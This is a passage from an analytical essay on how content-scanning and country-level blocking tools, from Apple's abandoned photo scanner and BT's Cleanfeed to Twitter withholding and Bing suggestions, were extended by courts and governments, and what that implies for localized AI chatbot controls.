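The fullest defense came a year later from Levy and Robinson (2022), two technical directors in British intelligence. In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, they wrote that they had found no reason why companies couldn't scan safely on users' devices in many situations. They said they weren't stating government policy, although their employers had an obvious interest in the subject.

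Levy and Robinson proposed a safeguard against "mission creep." The world's child-protection charities would agree on one list of images and publish a number that commits them to every entry on it. If someone changed the list, searches against it would fail, and outside auditors would confirm that it held only abuse images. This resembles Apple's plan, but with a shared list and auditors who can check the images themselves. It would make a covert change very hard. It wouldn't stop a parliament from openly voting to add terrorist images, since the auditors would then check a longer list. Levy and Robinson partly concede this when they say that the legal and policy challenges are probably harder than the technical ones, though they think both can be solved.

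They also argue that much of the danger already exists. Companies have matched photos on their servers against secret lists for years, with the same risk that someone tampers with the list. Makers of operating systems and antivirus software already have more powerful access to people's devices than a scanner in an app would.

This is a good point, but a government would find it much harder to publicly defend an order to write new spyware than an order to add entries to a list.

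Apple also held the keys to users' iCloud photos in 2021, and Daring Fireball notes that the authorities could compel Apple to use them. Even without the scanning system, Apple could not have refused a government demand by saying it was unable to access the photos that the system would have checked. Gruber and Thompson both guessed that Apple wanted scanning so that it could give up those keys and encrypt iCloud photos fully. If so, users would have accepted a narrow check on the phone in return for Apple losing access to everything else. Apple never said whether that was the plan.

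Neither Gruber nor Heer supported Apple's plan without reservations. Gruber saw almost no cause for concern if the features worked "as described and only as described", but said everything depended on that "if". Heer, writing at Pixel Envy, called the plan a reasonable compromise if it had more third-party oversight, but added that no universally trusted third party exists. He worried that without some compromise, governments would eventually require weaker encryption for everybody. He also doubted that Apple's reputation was much of a safeguard, because customers kept buying its products in record numbers despite reports of forced labor at its suppliers.

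### Apple changes its mind

In December 2022, Apple dropped the plan and announced fully encrypted iCloud backups. The encryption limited Apple's own access to user data without the narrow check it had proposed, and the British government later tried to reverse that limit by order.

In August 2023, Sarah Gardner, head of a child-safety campaign called the Heat Initiative, asked Apple's chief executive to honor the original plan. Gardner (2023) contains her email and Apple's reply, signed by Neuenschwander. He wrote that Apple had concluded it could not practically build the system "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users". Scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance", he wrote, and users couldn't know whether someone had reconfigured the tool to look for political activity. He added that building it for one government could also mean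 building versions for others, though two years earlier he had said that Apple would simply refuse governments' demands.

Apple knew the design better than anyone, so its reversal carries some weight. But Neuenschwander mentions no actual government demand in his letter, and Apple had good commercial reasons to present an embarrassing retreat as principled. He also argued against scanning iCloud content in general, which would rule out the server-side scanning that Thompson preferred. He never explained why the two-country rule or the human reviewers would have failed.

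A comment collected in Michael Tsai's *Apple Abandons CSAM Scanning* offers the plausible explanation that Apple couldn't realistically promise to disobey future laws requiring it to use a government's list. Heer had also become less sympathetic by then, writing in Pixel Envy's *Apple Issues Statement Ahead of Heat Initiative Launch* (2023) that the approach Gardner wanted "remains necessarily risky for all users".

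### The prediction nobody tested

Apple never launched its photo scanner, so no government had the chance to demand a longer list from a working system, and Apple never had to keep its promise to refuse. The episode therefore can't show whether the critics were right about what governments would have done, or whether Apple's safeguards would have held. Apple's letter shows only that the company came to share the critics' prediction.

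Some governments wanted scanning whether or not Apple had built it. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) notes that Britain's 2023 online safety legislation includes a provision for scanning encrypted messages for child abuse content, which fits the reply that such demands come from the law. But Gardner used Apple's abandoned announcement against it, asking the company to return to "the solution you unveiled". Publishing a design had given campaigners something specific to demand, although she wanted it used only for its original purpose.

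Apple did launch the Messages feature in December 2021, but EFF reported that the company had removed the notifications to parents. According to Apple's letter, the feature had expanded by August 2023. It was on by default for all child accounts, covered video as well as still images, and worked in several more parts of the phone. Outside developers could add it to their apps, and a related warning was available to users of any age.

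This large expansion in under two years partly confirms EFF's warning that Apple could easily extend the scanning beyond children. But the target was still nudity, the images stayed on the device, and Apple presented the expansion as its own choice. The Messages feature shows that a company can widen an existing classifier quickly, but not whether a government could have forced Apple to do so.

### How well the comparison fits AI

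Apple's plan was so controversial because it moved scanning from the company's servers to the user's phone. A hosted chatbot already runs on the provider's servers, where the provider receives every question and can alter any answer. The provider therefore never had the defense Apple used in the San Bernardino case, that it could not do what the government asked. Thompson thought scanning was acceptable on Facebook's servers, and a hosted chatbot is comparable to those. Critics of country-specific AI controls are left with the arguments from cost and precedent.

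The controls also affect users differently. Apple's system would have reported a photo's owner without removing the photo, while a chatbot filter withholds an answer and usually takes no action against the user. Because a wrong report could lead the police to investigate an innocent person, Apple's design required a minimum number of matches and a human review before any report. A filter can act on the first match without human review, so its mistakes are likely to be much more common, though each is less serious.

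A hosted chatbot filter would be easier to turn into a reporting system than Apple's scanner, though. Apple designed its encryption so that its servers couldn't count an account's matches below the threshold. A chatbot provider's servers already process the forbidden question and can usually link it to an account, so the provider would mostly just have to decide to report the user.

What the system can look for also matters. A hash list finds copies of known images, so a government that added a banned cartoon would catch that cartoon but miss a new one drawn the next day. A classifier trained on satire might catch both, and a developer can give a language model a new target by describing it in a sentence. Abelson and colleagues considered hash matching and machine learning very similar in their security risks, since anyone who controls the targets can misuse either. They are right about that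 shared risk, but one change to a general classifier can cover far more material than one new hash.

Such a system is also harder to audit. Under Levy and Robinson's scheme, an auditor could check that every image on a list showed child abuse. A published fingerprint of a chatbot's model would prove that nobody had changed the model, but an auditor would still have to ask it many questions to find out which subjects it avoids.

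In one respect, localized AI is clearly more exposed to government demands than Apple was. Apple insisted on a single list for the whole world, so giving in to one government would have changed the phones of users everywhere, which would have been hard to hide and hard to accept. A localized chatbot has different rules for different countries from the start, so the next government can ask for its own version without affecting users elsewhere.

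Models that run on the user's device are closer to Apple's case. A model that summarizes private messages on a phone may handle text that its developer never receives, so the developer can truthfully say it cannot hand that text over. If a government made the developer add a reporting function, the model would report on private content from the user's device, as Apple's scanner would have, and it could search for ideas as well as copies of known pictures.

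Levy and Robinson proposed something close to this in 2022. They suggested that language models on the phone could detect signs of grooming, warn the likely victim and encourage them to report it, leaving the decision to the user. In some cases, such as when an offender is making immediate plans to meet a child, they thought the app might report the conversation without asking the user.

In 2021, Abelson and colleagues objected that scanning text on phones would work badly. Europol was using a list of about 5,000 words, including slang for drugs and guns, and the researchers expected such a list to flag hunters, gun collectors and writers. A capable language model should make fewer of those mistakes. That would spare some innocent people, but it would also remove one practical reason for governments not to ask for scanning.

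## What courts and statutes make of an existing capability

Critics of Apple's scanning plan assumed that a company has a stronger legal position when it can't comply with a demand than when it refuses to. That depends mostly on the legal power the government or claimant relies on. Judges using a broad, general power usually consider how heavy the burden on the company would be, and an existing tool makes that burden look light. Some surveillance statutes, however, let a government order a company to build the tool, which makes inability a much weaker objection.

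### Statutes that distinguish using from building

Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 makes the distinction unusually explicit by creating two kinds of compulsory notice for communications companies. A technical assistance notice requires a company to provide help it can already give, while a technical capability notice can require it to develop an ability it lacks. The two notices appear in separate divisions of the text published by the Federal Register of Legislation (2025).

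The head of an intelligence or police agency can issue an assistance notice, but only the Attorney-General can issue a capability notice, and the communications minister has to approve it. If a company builds a tool for its own reasons, an agency can therefore seek its use through an assistance notice, which is the easier procedure. Neither notice may require a company to build a "systemic weakness" into its products.

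Section 253 of Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, as reproduced by GUARDINT, a research database on surveillance law, lets a minister issue a technical capability notice when necessary to ensure that a company "has the capability to provide any assistance" that a surveillance authorization may require. The power is meant for companies that lack such a capability. A company can still argue that building one isn't feasible, but EFF thought Apple's scanner would weaken that argument.

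### Burden in American courts

The United States has no equally general power to order new capabilities, so prosecutors have used the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to their work. The leading case is *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977). The FBI wanted to record the numbers dialed from two telephones in a gambling investigation, and the phone company refused to lease the FBI the lines it needed to do this discreetly.

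The Supreme Court ruled for the FBI. It said that courts may not impose unreasonable burdens on third parties, but found this burden small because the company would be paid and would have to do little work. The company also already used the same recording devices to check its bills and detect fraud, so it could hardly argue that using them for the FBI was unreasonable.

In 2016, the FBI wanted to get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino mass shooting. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable the phone's protections against guessing the passcode. Apple's Erik Neuenschwander estimated that this would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. That is little work for a company of Apple's size, so Apple also argued that creating the tool at all was dangerous and that more orders would follow. The government withdrew its request after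 an outside party unlocked the phone, and no court decided whether the burden was unreasonable.

The other case, in Brooklyn, is less famous but more relevant here because Apple could already extract data from the phone, which ran an older operating system. Apple had extracted data for the government in dozens of earlier cases. Magistrate Judge James Orenstein still refused to order Apple to help, mainly because he thought Congress had considered giving courts this kind of power and had chosen not to. The existing capability therefore didn't guarantee the government a win, though a magistrate judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

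### How BT's child-abuse filter became a copyright filter

The closest legal parallel to the worry about AI controls involves British Telecommunications (BT), Britain's largest internet provider. In 2004 BT voluntarily launched a filter called Cleanfeed to block web pages showing child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, supplies an encrypted list of addresses to block and updates it twice a day.

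Cleanfeed works in two stages. The network first checks whether a customer is requesting something from a server that hosts any listed page. If not, the request goes through normally. Otherwise, it goes to a second machine, which blocks it only if the exact address is on the list. BT can therefore block one page without blocking unlisted pages on the same server. BT paid a six-figure sum for the system, according to the later judgment in *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors* (Arnold, 2014).

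BT knew from the start that others might want to use the filter. McIntyre (2011), in *Newzbin2*, quotes a briefing to an association of network operators in which BT's director of internet services said BT "would simply cancel the project" if the pressure to extend it became too great. The director also thought copyright holders would probably sue somebody else.

In 2010, six Hollywood studios won a case against the company behind Newzbin, a site that helped people find pirated films. The site closed, but an almost identical one, Newzbin2, appeared at the same address, run by unknown operators who seemed to be abroad. The studios then asked the High Court to make BT block it. SCL's *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011) explains that this was a test case and that the studios planned to seek similar orders against the other large internet providers.

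A film industry representative told the press that the studios had started with BT because it was the largest provider and "already has the technology in place". The studios' draft order named Cleanfeed as a system BT could use to comply.

The court's power predates the filter, though. In 2003, the year before BT launched Cleanfeed, Britain added section 97A to its copyright act. The section lets the High Court issue an order against a service provider that knows somebody is using its service to infringe copyright.

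BT reportedly argued that an order would be the "thin end of the wedge" and lead to hundreds more, according to Silicon UK. The European Audiovisual Observatory's summary says BT also objected that the order would require general monitoring of customers, which EU law prohibited, and would violate the right to free expression because no law provided for it clearly enough. The judge, Richard Arnold, rejected both legal objections in July 2011.

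Arnold relied heavily on Cleanfeed in calling the order clear and precise. He reasoned that the order only made BT use "an existing technical solution which BT already employs for a different purpose". BT accepted that this was feasible and didn't claim the cost was excessive. McIntyre concludes that by adopting the filter, BT lost two defenses it might otherwise have had: that the block had no clear legal basis, and that BT's obligations would be uncertain.

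BT also couldn't defeat the order by showing that customers would be able to get around the filter. Everyone in court agreed that they would. Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers, suggested that adding an "s" to the "http" in the address might be enough. It also quotes Arnold's view that the order would be justified even if it stopped only a minority of users.

The parties spent the next three months arguing over the wording of the order. SCL's *Newzbin Block* (2011) prints the final version, which closely follows the existing tool, Cleanfeed. It covered the customers whose internet service already went through Cleanfeed and gave BT 14 days to start. The studios could add new addresses for the site by writing to BT, without going back to court.

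BT asked to be allowed to suspend Cleanfeed temporarily for operational reasons without prior approval. Arnold refused, and BT would need the studios' written consent or the court's permission, according to Casemine's summary of *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corporation & Ors v. British Telecommunications Plc*. Unless BT had another way to block Newzbin2, switching off Cleanfeed, its own voluntary child-protection filter, could now put it in breach of a copyright order.

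BT estimated that the block would cost about £5,000 to set up and £100 for each later notification. ISPReview's *Court gives UK ISP BT 14 days to block the Newzbin2 piracy* (2011) quotes Arnold's conclusion that this cost was "modest and proportionate". He made BT pay because it profited from the service the infringers used.

### Would the studios have won without Cleanfeed?

McIntyre thinks wider use was "inevitable" once BT had shown that blocking worked. I think this evidence supports a weaker claim, because there was already political demand for such blocks. In 2010 Parliament passed provisions that would have allowed courts to order the blocking of copyright-infringing sites. It was only after the BT ruling that the government announced it wouldn't bring them into force. By then, the communications regulator had reported that they wouldn't work well.

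The other providers' systems, which Arnold described in 2014, also complicate the story.

| Provider | Filter for child-abuse images | System for copyright orders |
|---|---|---|
| BT | Cleanfeed | Cleanfeed, later joined by a second system |
| Virgin | Web Blocker 2 | The same system, modified |
| TalkTalk | Detica | A separate system first used for parental controls |
| Sky | Mohawk | Hawkeye, developed only for copyright orders |
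| EE | A separate system | Procera, supplied by BT |

Sky already had a child-abuse filter that could block individual sites, but it spent another six-figure sum on a new system for copyright. A large provider could evidently afford to build a blocking tool from scratch, so BT might well have received an order even if Cleanfeed had never existed. But all five providers had some kind of child-abuse filter, so there is no provider without one for comparison.

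Cleanfeed probably mattered most in the first case, where it helped make BT the target and made the order easier to justify. Later copyright orders depended largely on that precedent. The providers stopped opposing them and only negotiated their wording, and Arnold decided most of the applications without a hearing.

### From copyright to counterfeit watches

The next extension came in 2014, when the luxury group Richemont asked the High Court to make the five providers block six websites selling fake Cartier, Montblanc and IWC products. No statute specifically allowed blocking orders for trade marks, as one did for copyright, so Arnold relied on the court's general power to grant an injunction when it is "just and convenient".

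The existing filters again helped the claimant. Arnold noted that the providers "already have the requisite technology at their disposal" and had bought much of it to block child-abuse images or offer parental controls. One more order would therefore cost each of them relatively little. The providers replied that their concern was the total cost of all the orders, and he accepted that he couldn't judge one order in isolation.

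In the BT case, Arnold predicted there would be no flood of applications. The copyright orders he listed three years later covered 41 websites, with applications pending for another 36. That is a substantial expansion from one website, though Arnold didn't consider it a flood, and BT's prediction of hundreds of orders looks exaggerated.

Cost limited the number of websites blocked. An unopposed application cost copyright holders around £14,000 per website, plus about £3,600 a year for monitoring and updates. Richemont said it had confirmed about 46,000 infringing websites. Blocking all of them at that rate would cost £644 million, excluding monitoring.

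Arnold granted the orders "after some hesitation", but he added safeguards that the BT order had lacked. The orders would expire after a set period, provisionally two years, unless the providers agreed to continue them or the court renewed them. The page shown to blocked users would have to identify who had obtained the order and state that users could ask the court to change or cancel it.

In 2018 the Supreme Court shifted the cost of implementing the blocks from the internet providers to the trade mark owners, UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2018) reports. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes Lord Sumption's reasoning that this was not "ordinarily or naturally" a cost of an internet provider's business. The ruling could slow escalation, because claimants have more reason to choose their targets carefully, or speed it up, because a provider that gets its money back has less reason to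 fight.

Over ten years, blocking spread from child abuse material to copyright and then to trade marks, partly because the technology was already there. This shows an escalation in topics, but it is weaker evidence about political censorship. Companies sought the copyright and trade mark blocks to enforce private rights, and they had to persuade a judge in a published ruling each time the law moved to a new area.

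### Britain orders Apple to keep a capability

The studios relied on an existing capability, Cleanfeed, but the British government's dispute with Apple is about one that Apple had deliberately removed. Advanced Data Protection (ADP), the encrypted iCloud option that Apple announced when it dropped photo scanning, keeps the encryption keys on users' devices, so Apple can't read the protected data even if it receives a lawful demand.

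In January 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, served Apple with a technical capability notice. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the notice reportedly required access to data stored by iCloud users anywhere in the world. Computer Weekly later reported from a tribunal document that the notice covered all iCloud data, including data outside Apple's Advanced Data Protection. The document used "assumed facts", which let the tribunal hear legal arguments in public without confirming what the secret order contained.

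Apple's inability to read the data didn't stop the government from demanding access. In February, Apple stopped offering ADP to new users in Britain and said existing users would have to turn it off within a certain period. It kept the feature available elsewhere. In a statement quoted in Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*, Apple said it had "never built a backdoor or master key" and never would. But without ADP, Apple holds the keys to much of a user's iCloud data. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, writes that Apple appears to have effectively complied by withdrawing the feature, though the details of the notice aren't public.

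Apple's legal challenge has been slow. In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, refused to keep the whole case secret. That October, the Financial Times reported that the government had replaced the worldwide notice with one aimed at British users. The tribunal then dismissed Apple's challenge because the circumstances had changed (Computer Weekly, *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*). Liberty (2026), a human rights group with its own case against the notices, announced in August that Apple had filed a second complaint.

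On 19 November 2026, the tribunal confirmed for the first time that the government had given Apple a notice. It hasn't decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two of Apple's five grounds of challenge. The first concerns whether the power reaches interception outside Britain, and the second whether the government can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. If Apple wins on the second, designing a capability out of a product could become a much better defense in Britain.

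The government said after the ruling that the notice "simply requires" Apple to "maintain the ability" to help the police and intelligence agencies. Apple had held the keys to most iCloud data for years, so the government could use the word "maintain" to present its demand as keeping an old arrangement rather than building a new one. BT's trouble in suspending Cleanfeed was similar. Building a capability can make new uses harder to refuse and the capability itself harder to remove.

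On the other hand, Apple's being able to withdraw ADP in one country probably protected people elsewhere. If Apple could only have changed iCloud for everybody, it would have had to weaken ADP worldwide, leave Britain or defy the order. But the government issued its second notice after the withdrawal, so the withdrawal may not have fully satisfied it.

Escalation under these powers is hard to measure because companies that receive a notice normally aren't allowed to disclose it. The public learned about Apple's notice through leaks, and the government refused for almost two years to confirm that it existed.

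### When location tools narrowed a demand

Country-level controls have sometimes given courts a reason to issue narrower orders. In an early example from 2000, two anti-racism groups sued Yahoo in France because people there could see auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its American site. Yahoo said it couldn't tell which visitors were French.

The Paris court appointed three experts, who estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70% of French users from their internet addresses, and closer to 90% if it also asked people to declare their nationality. The court noted that Yahoo already showed French advertisements to visitors from France. It ordered Yahoo to block the auctions for French users, even though the filter would miss roughly one in ten of them.

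So Yahoo's advertising technology helped defeat its claim that compliance was impossible, but it also made an order limited to France practical. The court also noted that Yahoo already banned auctions of things like human organs and drugs, and the judge thought that adding Nazi items would cost it very little. In January 2001 Yahoo banned them from its auctions worldwide, though it denied that the French ruling was the reason.

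*Google v CNIL* (2019) concerned Europe's "right to be forgotten", which lets people have certain results removed from searches for their names. France's data protection authority, CNIL, fined Google €100,000 for refusing to remove such results from every version of its search engine. Google had instead offered to hide them from people searching from the relevant country.

The EU's highest court sided mostly with Google. It held that EU law required Google to remove the results across the EU's member states and take measures to prevent or seriously discourage people there from finding them on its other versions. EU law neither required nor forbade worldwide removal. Geo-blocking made it workable to limit removal to the EU but didn't guarantee that limit, because a national authority could still order worldwide removal in a particular case after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

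In 2024, Australia's eSafety Commissioner similarly demanded that X remove videos of a bishop being stabbed in a Sydney church. X blocked the videos in Australia, but she argued that this wasn't enough because Australians could get around the block with VPNs.

In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp*, Justice Kennett of the Federal Court refused to extend a temporary order that had required X to hide the videos from everyone. The law required "all reasonable steps" to remove them for users in Australia, and he didn't think those steps included deciding what people in other countries could see. The ruling was only preliminary, and the Commissioner dropped the case the next month. Still, X would have had a much harder time making this argument if it couldn't block the videos in Australia alone.

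### From blocked websites to a model's answers

None of these rulings is about text that an AI model writes, though some apply to it better than others. Orders like Britain's notice to Apple concern access to communications and data, and could plausibly apply to a chatbot's stored conversations. But section 253 is about assistance with surveillance, so it isn't an obvious way to control what a chatbot tells people about the king.

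Blocking orders are a closer match, with one large difference. A court can list a website's address in an order, but a model writes a new answer each time. If a court ordered a developer to stop its model from insulting a monarch, the developer could reasonably ask what counts as an insult and how it would know it had complied. BT made a similar argument about uncertainty and lost.

An existing country-specific filter would weaken the developer's position here. The court could say that applying the filter to a new topic counts as compliance, as Arnold did with Cleanfeed. But a developer can often add a rule with little effort even without such a filter, so the filter's main legal effect might be to show a judge what a workable order looks like.

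If blocking a minority of users was enough to justify the order against BT, the fact that some people can jailbreak a chatbot is unlikely to be a complete defense for its developer. The developer may also lack some of the protections BT had. The EU rules that shielded internet providers from liability covered companies that merely transmitted information without selecting or modifying it. A chatbot composes its answers, so its developer would find it hard to qualify as a mere conduit.

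The geographic rulings should apply fairly well to filters and standing instructions. They are much less helpful if the restriction is trained into a shared model, because the developer then has no narrower option to offer a court.

Mistakes would also be harder to find. In August 2013, BT and Virgin blocked the website of the Radio Times, a television magazine, apparently because of an error in a notification from the Premier League. They corrected the mistake four days later. A blocked website is easy to notice, but a chatbot that becomes vague about a lawful subject may not look blocked. The notice that Arnold required in the trade mark case would be simple enough to adapt for chatbots.

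## What happened after online services built country-level blocking

Court orders widened BT's filter, and published judgments record the important steps. Twitter, Apple, Zoom and Microsoft have dealt with many governments at once, often in private, which is closer to what an AI developer faces. In their cases it is harder to tell why a control widened, because something else usually changed around the same time, such as a new law, a war, more users or a new owner.

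### Twitter's withheld posts

When Twitter introduced country-level withholding in January 2012, it gave the examples of France and Germany, which ban pro-Nazi content. Twitter said it would be "reactive only", meaning it would not screen posts before they appeared and would hide a post only after receiving what it believed was a valid legal request.

Twitter first used country-level blocking in October 2012, when police in Lower Saxony asked it to close the account of a neo-Nazi group that the German state had banned. Twitter hid the account in Germany and left it up elsewhere.

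Twitter received few requests at first and withheld little. In *Known Unknowns*, Tanash, Chen and colleagues (2015) added up Twitter's own reports for the first 18 months and found 108 requests from 19 countries. Twitter had withheld 117 tweets and nine accounts across seven of those countries. Turkey sent 14 of the requests, naming 46 accounts, but Twitter withheld nothing in response.

Twitter could have hidden those accounts in Turkey at any point in 2012 or 2013 but didn't, which is some evidence against the idea that governments get whatever a company can provide.

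The pressure rose after December 2013, when recordings of corrupt deals involving senior Turkish officials leaked online and four ministers resigned. *Internet censorship in Turkey* links the faster pace of blocking to these leaks because they spread on Twitter, bypassing news media that the government largely controlled. In March 2014 Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then prime minister, ordered Twitter blocked for failing to carry out Turkish court orders. He also demanded that it open an office in Turkey, but it declined. Turkey's highest court soon rejected the ban as a violation of free expression.

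According to Bianet's *The Two Faces of Twitter*, Twitter responded to the block by using its withholding tool in Turkey for the first time. Within three months it had withheld 17 accounts and 183 tweets. For the second half of 2014 it reported withholding 62 accounts and 1,820 tweets.

In the cost model, the threat went up while the cost of complying stayed the same. The tool still mattered because it let Twitter offer something short of deleting posts for everybody. Twitter had already accepted being blocked once rather than comply, so without the tool it may well have refused again instead of compromising.

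Changes in the law explain less of the increase in withholding. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2015* describes serious concerns about surveillance after Turkey passed a new security act in March 2015, but withholding had already jumped by then.

The topics had also moved far from Nazi propaganda. Tanash and colleagues used software to group withheld Turkish tweets by subject and found insults aimed at the prime minister and a large media company. Another group of tweets mocked a minister's proposal that Turkish web addresses should start with "ttt" instead of "www". Of 46 accounts that Twitter had hidden entirely, 36 were political and constantly criticized the government.

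India and Russia used country-level blocking for their own conflicts. *A Dataset of State-Censored Tweets* (Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer, 2021) found withheld tweets in 13 countries by mid-2020, with 98% of them in Turkey, Germany, France, India and Russia. The most common hashtags on tweets withheld in India concerned Kashmir. In Russia, the number of newly affected users peaked during a series of prosecutions of the Islamist group Hizb ut-Tahrir. In Turkey, it peaked during the 2018 military operation against Kurdish forces in the Syrian city of Afrin.

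Most of the Twitter users whose accounts were hidden appeared to live outside the country that was censoring them. Accounts hidden in India often gave a location in Pakistan, and many of those hidden in Turkey belonged to people in Germany or the United States who tweeted in Turkish. Police can't easily arrest users abroad, so hiding their posts is one of the government's few options.

Democracies also expanded the use of country-level blocking. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU decided to restrict Russian state media, and Twitter hid the accounts of Russia Today, Sputnik and others. In *State & Geopolitical Censorship on Twitter (X)*, Çetinkaya and Elmas (2025) identified 38 such accounts, all hidden in every EU country and in Britain. The war and the new legal measure adequately explain this expansion, although Twitter could apply the measure more easily because it had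 already had the blocking tool for ten years.

Elon Musk bought Twitter that October and later renamed it X. He had described himself as a defender of absolute free speech, so people paid attention in March 2025 when X hid the account of Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul, from users in Turkey. İmamoğlu had 10 million followers, and the main opposition party had just named him its presidential candidate. X also hid accounts belonging to his supporters, including students.

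The İmamoğlu case is consistent with what Çetinkaya and Elmas call Musk's "apparent willingness to comply with state demands", but Twitter had already been hiding Erdoğan's critics for eight years when Musk bought it. Showing that the new owner made a difference would require comparing how often the company granted similar requests from the same governments before and after the sale. The case does illustrate Volokh's point that the people who build a control can't decide how their successors will use it.

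### Apple's app store and engraving filter

Apple reviews every app in its App Store, takes a cut of sales, and lets iPhone users run only the apps it approves. It didn't build the store for censorship, but making it the only source of apps gave governments a single place to apply pressure. Android users can install apps from outside Google's store, so they can get around a removal by Google more easily.

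Apple removed the major VPN apps from its Chinese store in July 2017, according to Citizen Lab's *Engrave Danger* (2021). By May 2021 Apple had reportedly taken down tens of thousands of apps there, including foreign news outlets, gay dating services and encrypted messengers. Apple's transparency reports attribute nearly 1,000 removals in mainland China to government requests. Some of the other removals may have been unrelated to politics, but observers quoted by Citizen Lab say Apple built a system for removing apps it expected to upset officials, without waiting for an order.

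Apple made almost a fifth of its revenue in China and assembled nearly all its products there, so China had much more leverage over Apple than Turkey had over Twitter. China had also tightened its rules for foreign technology companies in 2017. It could probably have made any company in Apple's position remove VPN apps if the company already ran an app store there.

In July 2024, Apple removed several VPN apps in Russia at the request of the communications regulator, having already taken down the opposition's voting app there. It had removed the same kind of app in China seven years earlier. Apple didn't have to build anything new to comply with Russia's request, but Russia's wartime crackdown would explain the timing at least as well as imitation of China would.

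Apple's engraving filter matters less, but researchers could examine it in much more detail. Apple will engrave a short message on an iPad or AirTag, but its website rejects certain words. In May and June 2021, Citizen Lab tested the website in six regions with about 506,000 words and phrases, mostly from blocklists it had previously found in Chinese apps and online. When the site rejected one, software trimmed it letter by letter to find the exact term responsible.

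This uncovered 1,105 filtering rules. Every region blocked sexual and abusive terms, but political terms were a different story:

| Region | Political terms blocked |
|---|---|
| Mainland China | 458 |
| Hong Kong | 174 |
| Taiwan | 29 |
| Japan, Canada, United States | None found |

Apple's list of blocked words for Taiwan was a subset of its Hong Kong list, which was a subset of its mainland China list. Citizen Lab found strong evidence that Apple had started with the mainland list and cut it down, rather than starting with a short list and adding to it. The Hong Kong and Taiwan filters blocked words written in simplified characters that Apple couldn't engrave in those regions anyway, so nobody would have had a reason to add them there.

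The mainland list seems to have been partly copied from other companies' lists. It included threats against the staff of an online game, a fan site defunct since 2005 and ten people surnamed Zhang, most of them with no obvious political importance. Long stretches of older Chinese blocklists also appeared almost complete in Apple's filter, which is extremely unlikely to be a coincidence. Apple said it had curated its rules largely by hand and that no government agency or other third party had been involved.

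Citizen Lab published these results 13 days after Apple announced its photo scanner, and discusses the connection in *Apple Engraving Censorship Explained* (2021). While Apple was promising to keep governments away from the scanner's list, it was blocking engravings of "Chairman Mao" and "Falun Gong" in Taiwan, where no law required it to. An engraving filter is a much less serious tool than a scanner, and Apple probably took less care over it. But Apple seems to have blocked the political terms in Taiwan through carelessness, which a promise to refuse governments doesn't prevent.

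Citizen Lab's *Engrave Condition* (2022) reports that when the test was repeated the following February, Apple had stopped blocking the political terms in Taiwan but was still blocking them in Hong Kong. Carelessness could explain the original Taiwanese list, which Apple fixed after a report pointed it out, but not why Apple kept the Hong Kong list, which the same report had criticized.

Citizen Lab considered three other explanations. Hong Kong's 2020 security law lets police order companies to delete content, but it doesn't require them to filter in advance and would be hard to read as banning the phrase "freedom of the press" from an iPad. Apple might have wanted to protect customers from arrest, though it had no public policy of doing so. Citizen Lab found it plausible that Apple was trying to please Beijing, but said confirming this would require records of Apple's dealings with the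 government.

Apple hid the Taiwanese flag emoji from users whose phones were set to mainland China. In 2019 it extended this to phones set to Hong Kong or Macau, which affected more people without blocking any new content.

### When restrictions reached users in other countries

In June 2020, the video-call company Zoom ended meetings and closed the hosts' accounts, including accounts in the United States, in response to Chinese government demands. Activists outside mainland China had used Zoom to commemorate the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Zoom had no country-level control that could have limited the restrictions to mainland China.

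Zoom admitted it should not have affected users outside mainland China. It said it had been unable to block participants by country and would build a way to do so. With that tool, Zoom could have shut out anyone joining from mainland China while letting the American hosts keep their accounts and hold their meetings.

This is another example of the substitution effect, and it favors building the control, at least for people outside China. If Zoom would have ended a meeting anyway, the control makes little difference to people inside China. They would be worse off only if having an easier option led Zoom to grant requests it would otherwise have refused.

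Microsoft had country-level controls for its search engine Bing, but the restrictions still affected users outside the countries they were meant for. Bing had censored results in China since 2009. Citizen Lab's *Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (2022) tested whether Bing also left certain people's names out of its autosuggestions, the likely searches listed as a user types.

In December 2021, the researchers took the names of people with popular Wikipedia pages and looked for ones that Bing never suggested, even though people were searching for them. For American users with English settings, they found 32 such names in Chinese characters, of which 30 were politically sensitive in China. In a random sample of 120 names that Bing did suggest, only 11 were.

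Most of the missing names in the Latin alphabet belonged to pornographic performers, and the share of politically sensitive Chinese names wasn't significantly higher than in the comparison sample. But among Chinese names spelled in the Latin alphabet, all eight missing names were sensitive, compared with 18 of the 120 that weren't missing. The eight included Xi Jinping and Li Wenliang, the doctor who warned his colleagues about Covid-19.

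The same gaps appeared in the Windows search box and in DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine that uses Bing's suggestions. Microsoft blamed human error, according to Thubron's *Report says Microsoft is censoring politically sensitive Chinese names in the US*. The company had given the same explanation six months before the test, when Bing stopped showing American users images for "tank man", the protester who stood in front of tanks near Tiananmen Square.

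There is no sign that China asked Bing to censor suggestions in North America. China suspended Bing's suggestions inside the country for 30 days in December 2021, but Citizen Lab had already noticed in October that Xi's name was missing from suggestions for American users. This looks like spillover, but it is still relevant to escalation because users in Toronto lost the same suggestions whether the cause was a ministry's demand or an engineer applying the wrong list.

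Tencent's messaging app WeChat censors only accounts registered to mainland Chinese phone numbers, so on paper the control is confined to one country. But Citizen Lab found that Tencent also analyzed messages sent entirely between foreign accounts. It delivered those messages uncensored and used them to build up its list of things to censor in China.

### Controls that stayed narrow

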